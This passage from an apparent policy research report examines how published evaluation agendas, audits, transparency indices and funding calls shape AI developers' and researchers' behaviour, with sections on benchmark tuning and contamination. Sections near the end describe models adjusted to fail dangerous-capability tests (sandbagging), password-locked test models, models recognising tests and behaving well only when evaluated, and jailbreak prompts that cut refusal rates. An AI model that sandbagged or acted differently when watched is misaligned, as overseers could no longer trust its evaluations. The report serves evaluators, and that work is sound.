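Some companies also made their products harder to audit. In September 2019 IBM removed facial recognition from its public service, and Kairos put its software behind an expensive paywall after the second audit. Raji and colleagues think the audits had made companies wary. They accept that these restrictions stopped some developers from using flawed software, but business customers might still be using products that outsiders could no longer afford to test. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon announced in June 2020 that they would stop selling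 the technology to police, but this followed widespread protests over racial justice, so it is hard to credit the audits alone.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model on which companies can build many products. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) set out to get the developers of these models to share more information about them. It scores each developer on 100 published indicators, such as whether the developer discloses how much computing power it used in training, and gives one point for each satisfactory disclosure. Developers can read the list and the standard for earning each point.

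There have been three editions, and Exame was still reporting on the third in October 2026 (*Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*).

| Edition | Average score | Developers | Indicators | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 10 | Original 100 | The index's researchers, from public sources |
| May 2024 | 58 | 14 | The same 100 | The developers |
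| December 2025 | 41 | 13 | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged | Developers for 7 reports, researchers for 6 |

The averages suggest that developers became more transparent and then less so, but much of the rise and fall comes from changes in how the researchers ran the index.

In 2024 the researchers asked developers to report the information, rather than searching for it themselves. Developers could include facts they had never published, and they did so for an average of 16.6 indicators each, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024). These disclosures were worth 14.2 points, about two-thirds of the 21-point rise. The rest could reflect the different set of companies, facts the researchers had missed in 2023, or disclosures made between the two editions.

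The new disclosures varied widely in substance. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its first model card, a document describing a model and its limits, for the model being assessed. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed that training its model had produced 207 tonnes of carbon emissions. OpenAI's score rose by one point, and its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-generated text because it was inaccurate. Scores on the treatment of data workers rose from 17% to 50%, largely because several companies reported using no outside data workers. Such answers are useful to the public but don't require a company to change what it does.

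Bommasani and colleagues checked whether developers they had scored before did better than newcomers, a comparison borrowed from the facial analysis audits. The eight returning developers averaged only one point more than the six new ones, whereas in the facial analysis audits, the companies that auditors had already named did far better than the others. The most likely reason is that every developer in the 2024 index received the same list and a request to answer it. If so, publishing a list can get companies to respond even if they have never had a bad score, as long as someone asks them to. But the comparison leaves out companies that refused. The researchers approached 19 developers and 14 took part. Two of the other five, Cohere and Inflection, had been in the first edition.

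Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report that scores fell by about 17 points. They had made several indicators stricter and added developers such as xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each. They also had to write nearly half the reports themselves, and these scored about half as much as the companies' own.

The average score of the nine developers that appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by about 6 points, from 55 to 49. Seven of the nine wrote their own reports both times, and their average fell by less than 2 points. Developers that kept taking part therefore showed little general decline in disclosure, although they are probably the ones most willing to disclose.

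Individual developers' scores changed much more. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72, while OpenAI fell from 49 to 35 and Meta from 60 to 31. Some scores fell because developers stopped disclosing information. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs no longer disclosed the size of its training data. Both companies had the indicators when they wrote their reports. Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4, although it had published one for Llama 2. Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is harder to interpret, because the researchers wrote its 2025 report and assessed a closed model instead of an open one.

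Commercial motives could explain much of this. The three highest scorers in 2025 all sell mainly to businesses, which need to know about a model's risks before they build on it, and IBM advertises its trustworthiness. Google told the researchers that disclosing its computing power could reveal trade secrets, and copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data. Some participants in 2024 said they had taken part because customers asked about transparency.

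Scores can't separate these influences from the effect of the index. Bommasani and colleagues point to a more direct method, which Kogen used in a 2022 study of a similar index that ranked technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Kogen read the index's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced them.

### Safety frameworks and release plans

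The EU's Code of Practice may have changed what Google discloses. Google's latest safety framework mentions harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four compulsory risks, and Wan and colleagues take this as evidence that the Code affected the company's disclosures. Most evaluators of dangerous capabilities, though, would care more about a change in a developer's safeguards than about a new disclosure.

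The match suggests that Google made the addition to prepare for a test, but the evidence would be stronger if Google had said so. Google may have planned to cover manipulation anyway. It has also signed the Code, so it may have been meeting a commitment to assess the risk. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, helped write the Code, so he has some interest in its success.

The index may also have prompted some developers to disclose how they stop people from stealing a model's weights. The 2025 edition added an indicator on this. An earlier study by Wang and colleagues had found that 11 of 16 companies that made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration had published nothing on the subject by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 developers disclosed their security measures, and Wan and colleagues say the index led some of them to do so. The two studies covered different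 companies, so the proportions are not directly comparable. A company could also have earned the point by describing security measures it had used for years.

Other companies weakened safety commitments that they could expect reviewers to examine. The Future of Life Institute, a US AI safety think tank, grades developers twice a year. Its July 2026 ranking covered nine companies in six categories, including risk assessment and safety frameworks, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments. Repeated grading didn't prevent this, though nobody knows whether the companies would have weakened their commitments further without it.

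Meta still rose two places in the same ranking. A rank depends on what the other companies do, so it can improve while a developer's own commitments weaken.

Companies can also decline to cooperate. Mistral, which came last, did not answer the institute's survey, and neither did Alibaba, xAI or DeepSeek. Mistral said the assessment did not suit its approach of releasing models that users can download and modify. Participation in the transparency index fell from 14 developers in 2024 to 7 in 2025, when researchers contacted 23. One company said it was too busy to take part, and another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a business that sells to other businesses.

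Developers may also change a release because of a discovery about the model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a few trusted organisations access to its Mythos model, because the model could help attackers find security vulnerabilities. NDTV also reports that the US government then blocked the company from releasing it to foreigners for about two and a half weeks in June. These were large changes, but the first followed from what the model could do and the second from a government order, so neither shows how Anthropic would respond to an evaluator that merely announced a topic.

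Changes in the next edition of the transparency index will be similarly hard to attribute. EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and penalties for breaking the relevant rules began in August 2026. Wan and colleagues matched their indicators to the official template for these summaries and expect scores to rise as a result, but the law would explain that rise better than the index would.

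### How large and how broad the responses were

The largest measured response was in gender classification, where Microsoft and Megvii closed around nine-tenths of their accuracy gaps within 15 months of the first test. The auditors had identified a specific failure, and the companies could fix it without giving anything up, as overall accuracy also improved. IBM closed only about half its gap in the same period, so results varied even with a narrow and well-publicised target.

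Responses to the transparency index varied more. Between the first two editions, AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one, although both had the same list and seven months to act on it. In 2025, the researchers scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five finished in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid a very low score but see little benefit in a very high one. If an evaluator publishes a long list, big companies might therefore do only enough to avoid standing out.

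Developers also tended to choose the easiest items within a topic. In 2024, 12 of 14 developers described the risks of their models and 8 gave examples, but only 5 had evaluated unintentional harms such as bias and only 4 had evaluated deliberate misuse. When a topic is as broad as "risks", nearly every developer can respond without doing much of the testing the evaluator had in mind.

Some items got almost no response in any edition. Putting an item on a public list did little when the answer could cost the company money or expose it to a lawsuit. In 2025 no developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, though 12 of 13 published capability results. The overlap figures could make those results look less impressive. Access to training data scored 20% in 2023 and 7% in 2024, which Bommasani and colleagues attribute to the legal risk of revealing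 copyrighted, private or illegal material.

It is still unclear whether publishing an evaluation topic draws developers' effort away from other topics. If Buolamwini and Gebru had also tested age estimation in their first audit and kept the results private, the 2019 figures could have shown whether Microsoft neglected age while it worked on gender.

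## How tuning to a published topic works and how it is measured

A developer that knows a test's topic but none of its questions can still raise its model's score, sometimes by a lot. Most of the steps involved are ordinary model development.

### From a topic to a higher score

Suppose an evaluator announces that it will test whether models follow precise instructions, such as "write exactly three paragraphs". The developer collects existing tasks of this kind, has another model write thousands more, and trains its own model on them. Because a program can count paragraphs, the developer can also train the model by trial and error, rewarding it each time the program finds that its output follows the instruction. The developer saves several versions during training, tries them on public tests that resemble the announced one, and keeps the version that scores best.

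*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes most of these steps in detail, because the team released its training data and code along with its models. The team started from Meta's Llama 3.1 and picked the skills it wanted to improve, including maths, coding, safety and precise instruction following. For each skill, it chose public benchmarks to guide development, gathered or generated training examples, and used the benchmark scores to help choose the data mixture. This was a legitimate use of benchmarks, since the team needed some way to tell whether its model was good.

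A developer can also tune to a topic through its choice of pretraining data, the huge body of text used in the first stage of training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that the developers of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 chose this data after extensive trials against benchmarks.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), largely from Apple, measures the gain from choosing training data to match particular tests. The researchers ranked a sample of 10 million web documents by how closely each resembled example questions from ten benchmarks. They trained a small classifier to recognise high-ranking documents, ran it over the whole collection and kept the top 10%. Models trained on this selection needed only 35–55% as much computing power to match models trained on other carefully filtered data. Leaked questions don't explain the advantage, since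 removing documents that overlapped with the test questions lowered the average score by just 0.2 points. The method needs example questions, so announcing only a topic gives developers less help, but they can often take examples from older public tests on the same topic.

For a safety topic, the developer collects harmful requests on the listed subjects, pairs them with refusals and trains the model on the pairs. A careful developer also adds similar-looking harmless requests so the model doesn't refuse everything.

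Refusals learned this way may depend on how the user phrases the request. The smallest Tülu 3 model refused 95% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a public safety test. It refused only 62% in a second test, which placed requests from HarmBench inside "jailbreak" prompts written to get around refusals. One comparison model, Qwen 2.5 72B, did slightly better on the jailbreak prompts than on the plain requests, so the gap isn't inevitable. Still, an evaluator that used only plain requests would have overrated most of the smaller models.

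### Giving every model the same practice

In 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models to measure how much this kind of preparation distorts comparisons between models. Base models have been through pretraining but not the later training that produces a chat assistant. The models tested ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The main tests were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on world knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

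They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, because technical reports from about then begin to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer material to pretraining. Moving the date by a few months made little difference. Newer models might score higher simply because they used more computing power, so the researchers fitted this equation:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

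Here A is a model's accuracy and C is the computing power used to pretrain it. c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, r is the score from guessing, and α is how quickly accuracy rises after that point. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is random noise. The main quantity is θ, the lead of newer models over older ones that used the same computing power. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

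The correction was to give every model the same training on the task before testing it. For MMLU, the training data was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K it was about 600,000 maths problems. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and θ became small and statistically insignificant.

Two experiments support the idea that practice caused newer models' lead over older ones. In one, the researchers trained copies of older models on the practice material. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had, and the difference disappeared after both groups received further practice.

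The other experiment changed the format of the questions. ARC, a science test, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, usually measure which answer a model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without listing the options. Newer models had no significant lead on either test in this format, but they had a large lead when the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice style. Their lead on MMLU disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the options. Memorising the questions would not produce this pattern. The newer models had mostly become better at answering multiple-choice questions, and did not necessarily know more.

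The effect was large enough to change conclusions about which models were best. The correction moved models by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking of 56, and it moved one by 21. Models had also appeared to improve since November 2023 for a given amount of computing power, but the correction cut that improvement to about a sixth of its original size. The researchers found similar results on five harder benchmarks and on 36 chat models.

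Practice also changed the scale at which an ability first seemed to appear. Untuned models began to beat guessing on MMLU at around 10²² computing operations, while models tuned on 64,000 practice questions began to beat it at about 6 × 10²⁰. An evaluator who waits for a model to cross a threshold on a direct test could therefore miss an ability that a little training would bring out.

The correction can show that one model's lead over another is no larger than some extra practice would produce. It can't show which developers gave their models this practice, or whether they did so deliberately, because most keep their training data secret. It also can't show whether practice reveals an ability or teaches it. On MMLU, practice more likely revealed what the older models already knew, since questions from other tests would have taught them few of the facts they needed. On GSM8K, practising on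 600,000 maths problems may well have taught the models some maths.

The method also requires the evaluator to have suitable practice material and permission to train the model. Both would be hard to get when testing whether a company's unreleased model can help with biological weapons.

### Later work on the correction

Many current models have been further trained to reason through problems step by step. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried the correction on small models of this kind and found that the results depended heavily on the practice material. One maths model's score on the MATH500 benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on which dataset supplied its 1,000 training examples. An evaluator could therefore reach quite different conclusions by choosing different practice problems.

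Wang and Heckel propose a version that needs almost no practice material. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then answers each of the remaining test questions repeatedly, and the training rewards whichever answer it gives most often. The evaluator never shows it the answers to these questions. Because training on the test's own questions could inflate the scores, they also trained on one half of MATH500 and tested on the other. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

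Before the correction, versions of a 7-billion-parameter maths model that developers had trained for reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. Afterwards, the lead almost vanished. Some of the initial gap may reflect different test set-ups, since the uncorrected scores come from the papers that introduced each model. One type of model, trained on the outputs of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept its advantage. This is reassuring, because a correction that removed every difference would be useless. These results may not hold for the largest models, since the models tested had at most about 8 billion parameters.

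### Unseen tests of the same skill

An evaluator can also measure tuning with a second test that the developer did not use. Lambert and colleagues did this with their own models by setting aside a group of "unseen" tests and not looking at the models' scores on them during development.

Tülu 3's developers used IFEval to guide their work on instruction following. IFEval uses 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check. Their unseen test had 52 new kinds, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. The smallest Tülu 3 model scored 82.4% on IFEval and 24.3% on the unseen test, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored 83.2% and 27.8%.

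Such a gap can also arise if the new test is simply harder. It is better to compare how much a given piece of training raises each score. In the first two rows below, "before" is a model trained without the data in question and "after" is the full model from the same stage of training.

| Change in training | Test used in development, before and after | Unseen test, before and after |
|---|---|---|
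| Synthetic data aimed at particular skills | IFEval: 53.6 → 72.8 | New instructions: 18.0 → 17.6 |
| Maths data | MATH: 23.5 → 31.5 | DeepMind Mathematics: 23.3 → 32.3 |
| Later training on preferred answers | MATH: 31.5 → 42.0 | DeepMind Mathematics: 32.3 → 33.0 |

The synthetic data raised the IFEval score by 19 points but did not improve performance on new kinds of instruction. The maths data helped about equally on MATH and an unseen maths test. Further training the model to prefer better answers raised the MATH score by another 10 points, but the unseen test score by less than one point.

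The team traced part of that last difference to formatting. MATH often calls for answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting equations, and the models had started to use it everywhere. This interfered with their work on the other test and with the program that extracted their answers. A developer can therefore teach a model a habit that helps it on one test but harms it on another, even when both cover the same topic.

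Meta's own version of Llama 3.1 showed about the same drop from IFEval to the new instructions. Lambert and colleagues suspect that models in general have overfitted to IFEval's 25 kinds of instruction. They can't check this for Meta's model because its training data isn't public.

### Overlap checks

An overlap check looks for test questions in the training data. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) reports searching about 6 million examples from 309 tasks for exact copies, shared runs of 13 tokens (words or pieces of words), and passages with the same meaning in different words. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar comparison of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test problems.

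Outsiders can rarely check how much a model's training data overlaps with a test. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, looked at the main models of 30 developers and found adequate information on overlap for only nine. Four of those developers had released their training data, and the other five had published their methods and results for measuring overlap. Without the data, researchers can prompt a model with the start of a test question and see whether it completes the rest. But a developer could train the model not to reveal what it has seen, so a failure to complete the question is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it.

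Even a perfect overlap check would miss practice on similar tasks. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) makes this clear because it combines strict removal of overlap with many different tests. Mehta and Chen trained separate copies of the NVIDIA model on five sets of tasks. They work at Surge AI, which built the tasks, so they have an interest in good results. Before the coding run, they removed every task from any software project that appeared in three coding benchmarks. They also removed charts and documents that matched those in two of the company's own tests.

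The gains still depended heavily on how closely the test resembled the training:

| What the model practised | Test | Conditions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | SWE-bench Pro V2 | Same software tools as in training | +5.2 |
| Coding | SWE-bench Verified | Same software tools as in training | −0.5 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Same software tools as in training | +6.3 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Different software tools | +1.6 |
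| Reading charts | Chartography | With the tools used in training | +11.2 |
| Reading charts | Chartography | Without tools | +0.2 |
| Answering questions about documents | AutomationBench | Office tasks unlike the training | +8.0 |

Chance could explain the three smallest changes. The two Terminal-Bench rows used the same questions and differed only in the software through which the model worked. An evaluator that announces both its topic and its software may therefore help developers noticeably more than one that announces only the topic. In the last row, the model had learned to look things up in PDF documents and then did so in spreadsheets, which shows that practice can teach skills that carry over beyond the test.

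### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

The coding practice may have failed to help on SWE-bench Verified partly because of the benchmark itself. It consists of 500 real bugs and feature requests from 12 public Python projects. A model receives the description and the code from before the fix, and succeeds if its changes pass hidden tests. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers had screened 1,699 problems from an earlier one, and it became a standard measure of coding ability.

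In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

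That is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score around 84%. Scores further above that would more strongly suggest that the model had information about the tests that it couldn't have worked out.

OpenAI also found signs of this. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning mentioned a setting it had apparently learned from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some problems.

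In *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on its own runs of the test, the research group Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed", although it had earlier estimated an error rate of only 5–10%. Epoch AI deletes each project's later history before a run because models could otherwise look up the human solution.

SWE-bench Verified disclosed far more than an evaluation agenda would. Its problems and solutions were public before the benchmark existed, so its decline is mainly evidence about the effects of publishing test content. OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark on the same topic, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. But a replacement may not stay useful for long. By November 2026, Nemotron 3.5 Super could solve 86.9% of SWE-bench Pro V2 before Mehta and Chen trained it.

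### Fresh and private tests

A test written after a model's training ended should be safe from contamination, but it can be hard to know when training ended. Developers usually state a "knowledge cutoff", the date of the latest material in the pretraining data. But later stages of training can include newer material, according to *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), a report on an AI system that took a physics olympiad exam. Models released months apart may also share the same pretraining. Evaluators can be confident that a model didn't train on a test only if they publish the test after the model's release.

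Newly written tests soon need replacing, and new questions make it harder to compare models from different years. Private tests last longer, but Zhang and colleagues note that everyone else has to trust the organisation that holds them, unless it shares them with an independent party. Developers can still practise on the topic of either kind of test, as with the genomics tests in NIST's programme. However, with both kinds an evaluator can change the format without warning, which would expose the kind of narrow learning that Lambert and colleagues found.

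Contamination can also affect tests of dangerous abilities. Zhang and colleagues cite the research lab Transluce's finding that Claude 3.5 "solved" broken capture-the-flag exercises with memorised answers. A developer worried about a safety threshold would want to catch this, because it makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

### Models adjusted to fail

A developer that wants a low score on a test for dangerous abilities could adjust its model to do badly on the listed tasks without removing the underlying ability. If someone later steals or retrains the model, the ability may come back.

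Evaluators guard against this through elicitation, which means working to get a model's best performance before recording a score. An evaluator might train the model to use tools and follow instructions, so that a refusal or a low-effort attempt doesn't count as inability. If a remaining failure has a simple fix, as when the model gets a command's format slightly wrong or gives up early, the evaluator makes the fix and tries again. The evaluator does count a failure that comes from misunderstanding a difficult technical idea.

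An evaluator should be suspicious if a model solves hard exercises but fails easy ones, or does worse than its predecessor on basic tasks. The evaluator can also test the evaluation procedure on a model trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure doesn't find that ability, it probably won't find one that a developer has hidden.

The practice-before-testing correction works similarly on models that nobody has tampered with. Wang and Heckel found that base models did poorly at diagnosing patients from clinical records, but after a little practice they were about as accurate as doctors, because only unfamiliarity had hidden the ability. It isn't clear that their method would work on a model trained to fail, because it rewards the model's most common answer. If the model gave the same wrong answer every time, practice would probably reinforce it.

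Elicitation also removes refusals that a developer trained in good faith. An evaluator therefore needs to measure both what the model does for an ordinary user and what it can do with its refusals removed. If a developer responds to an announced topic by training better refusals, the first result should improve and the second should stay the same.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators post agendas, papers and sample tasks on the internet, and developers train models on internet text, so a later model may recognise a test. When OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only the identifying code of one SWE-bench Verified problem, the model described the problem and produced the exact change that had fixed the bug, including the line numbers.

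A model's recognition of a test matters more if it changes how the model behaves. On a coding test, the main danger is that the model recites an old answer. But in a test of whether a model would sabotage its users' work, a model that recognises the test might behave well only during the test.

Researchers call this "evaluation awareness". *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which describes the AI Security Institute's tests for sabotage of AI research, distinguishes two sources of it. A model can sometimes recognize a test from the surroundings, for instance because the files look artificial, and sometimes from the task itself, because hardly anyone yet gives models work with such high stakes.

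The institute worries less about suspicion that comes from the task itself. If a model would be just as suspicious of the same task in real use, its behaviour in the test would still be a fair guide to its behaviour in real use. To separate this suspicion from other kinds, the researchers collected records of models doing real work and compared how often models suspected a test there and in the actual tests.

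This gives some reason to think that publishing a topic does less damage than publishing sample tests. A model that has read an agenda might suspect a test whenever it gets a chance to sabotage research, both in tests and in real use. Sample tests could teach it to recognize the evaluator's files and instructions, which it would not find in real use. The argument is weaker for work that nobody has yet given to models, because the institute has no real cases to compare with its tests.

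Evaluators can add a unique code, called a "canary string", to their files so that developers can find the files and leave them out of training. This helps only if the code stays attached. Zhang and colleagues point out that evaluators use canary strings inconsistently and that anyone can remove them. News articles about a test are unlikely to include one, and an agenda meant to reach as many people as possible will generate many articles.

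### When practice is real improvement

Training a model on a useful task can make it more useful, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ask why developers shouldn't train for the tasks they expect their models to do. A customer who needs a model to fix Python code won't mind that the developer trained it with a benchmark in mind. This defence of tuning holds if the model also improves on tasks on the same topic that the developer did not train for and the evaluator had not tested.

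By that standard, the maths data in Tülu 3 produced a real improvement, at least across two maths tests, while the synthetic data for instruction following mostly prepared the model for IFEval. In the Nemotron study, a copy trained on single requests improved by 8.3 points on a test of longer conversations. The defence can therefore apply to a developer's work on one skill but not on another, so general arguments about whether tuning is fair are of limited use.

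Whether a gain carries over to other tests may depend on how many topics the developer prepares for. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the model whose data matched ten standard benchmarks came first on those ten, averaging 66.5 against 64.8 for the usual method of choosing data. On 39 other benchmarks it came third, with 44.2 against 46.3. In smaller training runs, a model whose data matched a single test of language understanding scored 27.7% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, while one whose data matched all ten benchmarks scored 48.9%.

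The researchers also tried the opposite, choosing data to match the 39 other benchmarks and then testing on the original ten. This worked slightly better than the usual method. Matching five benchmarks instead of one brought no benefit, but results improved steadily as they added more. If the same is true of evaluation agendas, a long and varied list would encourage general improvement more than a list of two or three narrow topics. This is quite uncertain, because the study used fairly small research models and the targets came with example questions.

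A gain can also carry over to other tasks while another behaviour gets worse. The copy of Nemotron trained on document tasks completed more office tasks, but the share of tasks in which it broke at least one rule rose from 34.7% to 40.0%. An evaluator who counted only completed tasks would have missed that rise.

A model tuned to refuse dangerous requests may not refuse them when the wording or format is unfamiliar. The Tülu 3 team set aside unseen tests for every skill it worked on except safety, so it couldn't tell how much of its safety score would carry over to unseen tests. An evaluator that announces a safety topic would need at least one safety test in a format the developer has not seen.

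## How researchers and funders respond to published priorities

Evaluators need unseen tests, and many of the people who could build them work at universities or small companies. Funders, government institutes and developers have therefore published lists of the evaluations they want, usually with an offer of money. Few records show how researchers responded to these lists, so the best measurements come from grants in other sciences and from studies of which datasets AI researchers use.

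### Calls for new evaluations

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, issued calls for proposals in November 2023 and February 2025. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* announced grants in May 2024. AISI was taking applications for them that November, when it also opened a bounty for new evaluations. Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* invited outsiders in 2024 to propose tests of advanced AI models.

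| Call | Topics | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2023 | AI agents doing consequential real-world tasks | $25 million in total |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | AI research, adapting to hostile environments, undermining human oversight, cyberattacks | Usually $0.2–5 million per grant |
| AISI bounty, 2024 | Autonomous abilities such as self-replication, and software that improves agents' performance | Usually £3,000–15,000 per successful task, plus £2,000 for computing |
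| AISI grants, 2024 | Protecting society from risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks | Up to £200,000 per grant, £8.5 million in total |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy, manipulation, misalignment, science, languages, societal impacts and others | No amount stated |

The 2023 call has the clearest results. Open Philanthropy closed it in July 2024 after awarding $25 million in grants. The British and American institutes used at least two of the resulting benchmarks, Cybench and LAB-Bench, in their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag exercises, the hardest of which take people days, and LAB-Bench covers scientific skills such as designing protocols. The institutes published their Claude results in November 2024, so governments were using outsiders' tests within about a year of the call. Some of those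 tests were already becoming less useful, since Claude matched or beat human experts in two of LAB-Bench's five categories.

Several of the grants paid for similar work. Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $2.9 million for a benchmark of AI agents' cyber abilities and also funded cyber benchmarks at New York University ($2.1 million), the University of Maryland ($1.7 million) and Straumli ($400,000). In April 2025 it added $265,000 for hacking benchmarks by the professor Daniel Kang, according to Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks*. These grants total about $7.4 million for one subject, although the call covered consequential tasks in general. The overlap may still be useful, because a second benchmark can help reveal tuning to the first.

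There is less evidence on AISI's bounty. AISI extended the first deadline by two weeks because more people were interested than it had expected, but its announcement lists no finished tests. In a 2024 blog post, *Getting started with model evaluations*, one applicant describes taking an introductory AI safety course, learning that the institute particularly wanted tests of autonomous agents, and drawing ideas from its judging criteria.

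AISI's grants programme is weaker evidence about evaluation agendas, because it focused mostly on protecting society once AI is in use. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that AISI expected to fund around 20 projects with the first £4 million.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't name any funded projects either, and its list of priorities is so long that it would be hard to tell whether it had influenced anyone. The company described all three of its broad areas as its highest priorities, and these included tests for harmful bias, which the British agenda leaves to others. Anthropic also offered applicants help from its own experts. This probably makes the tests better, but Anthropic may see their content before they are finished.

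### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

A researcher who wins one of these grants might have done the same work anyway. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to change what American biomedical scientists study. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets scientists propose their own topics for many of its grants, but it also runs competitions on topics it has chosen, such as treatments for opioid abuse or childhood brain tumours. It set aside roughly $2–3 million for each competition that Myers studied.

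Myers combined data on the money available in each competition, how closely the topic resembled each scientist's earlier publications, and whether the scientist applied. If scientists who work far from a topic apply only when much more money is available, the extra amount indicates how hard they find it to switch. The model also accounts for competition, since a scientist's chances depend on who else applies.

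Getting scientists to change their work was expensive. Myers (2019) estimated that a 30% change in a scientist's work, a common size of change in the data, would take roughly $4 million in expected funding, which is more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the cost of a one-standard-deviation change at a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers considered a change of that size small.

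Scientists cared much more about how close a topic was to their own work than about how much money was on offer. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Myers also tested whether winning changed scientists' work by comparing applicants with equally good proposals whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the competition's topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. Targeted grants may still be worth their higher cost because they seemed to attract more productive scientists.

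The $4 million figure probably overstates the cost for much AI evaluation. Biomedical scientists spend years training in a narrow specialty, whereas a computer scientist who has built a coding benchmark can reuse many of the same skills and tools for a cyber benchmark. The figure probably overstates the cost less for tests of whether AI systems can help with biological weapons, because those tests need expert biologists. A funder that wants a benchmark also needs only one finished project, so it may not matter if the researcher later returns to an old topic. It matters more if the benchmark stops being useful and needs replacing.

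Even so, the estimate helps explain who might respond to each call. Open Philanthropy's largest grants in 2025, at about $5 million, could be enough to get an established scientist to change topics. A £15,000 bounty is almost certainly too small for that, so it would mostly attract people who already work on something similar or who, like the blogger, are new to the field. Some larger grants also support people already working on the topic. Kang, for example, had received support from Open Philanthropy in January 2024.

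European evidence is less favourable to targeted grants. In *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, RoRI, which studies research funding, compared targeted and open grants from Norway's and Switzerland's research councils. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus. But across all of a researcher's papers, topics changed gradually and by similar amounts under both kinds of grant. RoRI doesn't conclude that targeted grants are ineffective. It looked only at publications, and the programmes had very different aims.

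### Separating the list from the money

All these grants combine a list of topics with an offer of money, so we can't tell from them what the list would have done alone. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, come closest to separating the two. They studied calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, each on a type of research the foundation wanted to strengthen. They measured how closely scientists' publications resembled the text of the call, before and after it was issued, for winners, rejected applicants, and comparable scientists who had not applied.

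Applicants moved towards the topic more than scientists who had not applied. But rejected applicants moved at about the same rate as winners, and differences in how much the two groups published afterwards did not explain this. Receiving the money therefore seems to have had little effect on what applicants studied. Perhaps writing a proposal gave rejected applicants ideas and collaborators that they kept.

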